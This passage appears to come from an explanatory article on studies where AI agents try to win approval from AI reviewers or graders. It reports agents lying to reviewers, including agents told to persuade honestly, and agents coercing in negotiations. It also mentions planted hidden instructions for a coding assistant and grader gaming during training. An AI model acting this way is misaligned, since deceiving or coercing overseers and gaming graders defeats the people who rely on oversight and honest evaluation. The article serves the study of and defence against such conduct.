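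Lies were much more effective than threats. When the proposer was told to deceive, reviewers approved 43% of the proposals that came with a false claim and 27% of the rest. In data protection, the rates were 48% and 16%. They were nearly equal in code review, but proposers there often made claims about how the company would use the program, such as which internet traffic could reach it. The reviewer had no document to check these claims against and repeated them as fact. Proposers told to persuade honestly also made false claims in 57% of runs, compared with 3.5% of neutral runs.

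Proposers got extra chances after a rejection, which complicates all these comparisons. If a reviewer had a 10% chance of approving a bad proposal at each decision, four independent decisions would raise the chance of approval to 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%, even if the proposer had no skill. But the proposers that made threats had the same extra chances and gained only 5.7 points, so persistence alone probably explains little of the 31-point effect of deception.

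Threats worked better when the two models were equals. In a separate test, each model tried to schedule a meeting at its own user's preferred time. A model that negotiated fairly got that time in 2.7% of runs, and one told to coerce got it in 53.5%. Another 44.7% of the coercive runs ended with no meeting, often because the threatening model rejected a compromise. The reviewers may have been less likely to give in because they had a written policy to apply, while the negotiators had only a preference to defend.

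Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their coercion test assumes badly designed oversight, since no sensible company would let an agent file complaints against its own reviewer. Developers can remove that power, stop the agent from repeatedly appealing a rejection, and let the grader check facts independently. Developers would also need to guard against hidden instructions like those the agent in AISI's test planted for a coding assistant. Smith and colleagues did not study these attacks because other researchers have already examined them at length.

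### Offering a model money

None of the proposers was told to offer a bribe. The nearest test comes from the prompting folklore that models give better answers if the user promises a tip or makes a threat. Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2025 that models tend to do better when people threaten them.

In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you – but will you care?*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) gave several models difficult multiple-choice questions in science and engineering, with and without added lines that promised large sums of money or threatened harm. Neither generally made a significant difference to overall accuracy. Accuracy on individual questions sometimes rose or fell a great deal, but there was no way to predict which.

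Unlike a bribed grader, which can simply raise a score, the models in that test could respond to a tip only by answering correctly more often, which they may not have been able to do. The swings on individual questions are also a concern, because an agent in training can try many wordings and keep whichever scores best. The agent would get the higher score whether the grader was responding to the offer of money or only to an odd sentence.
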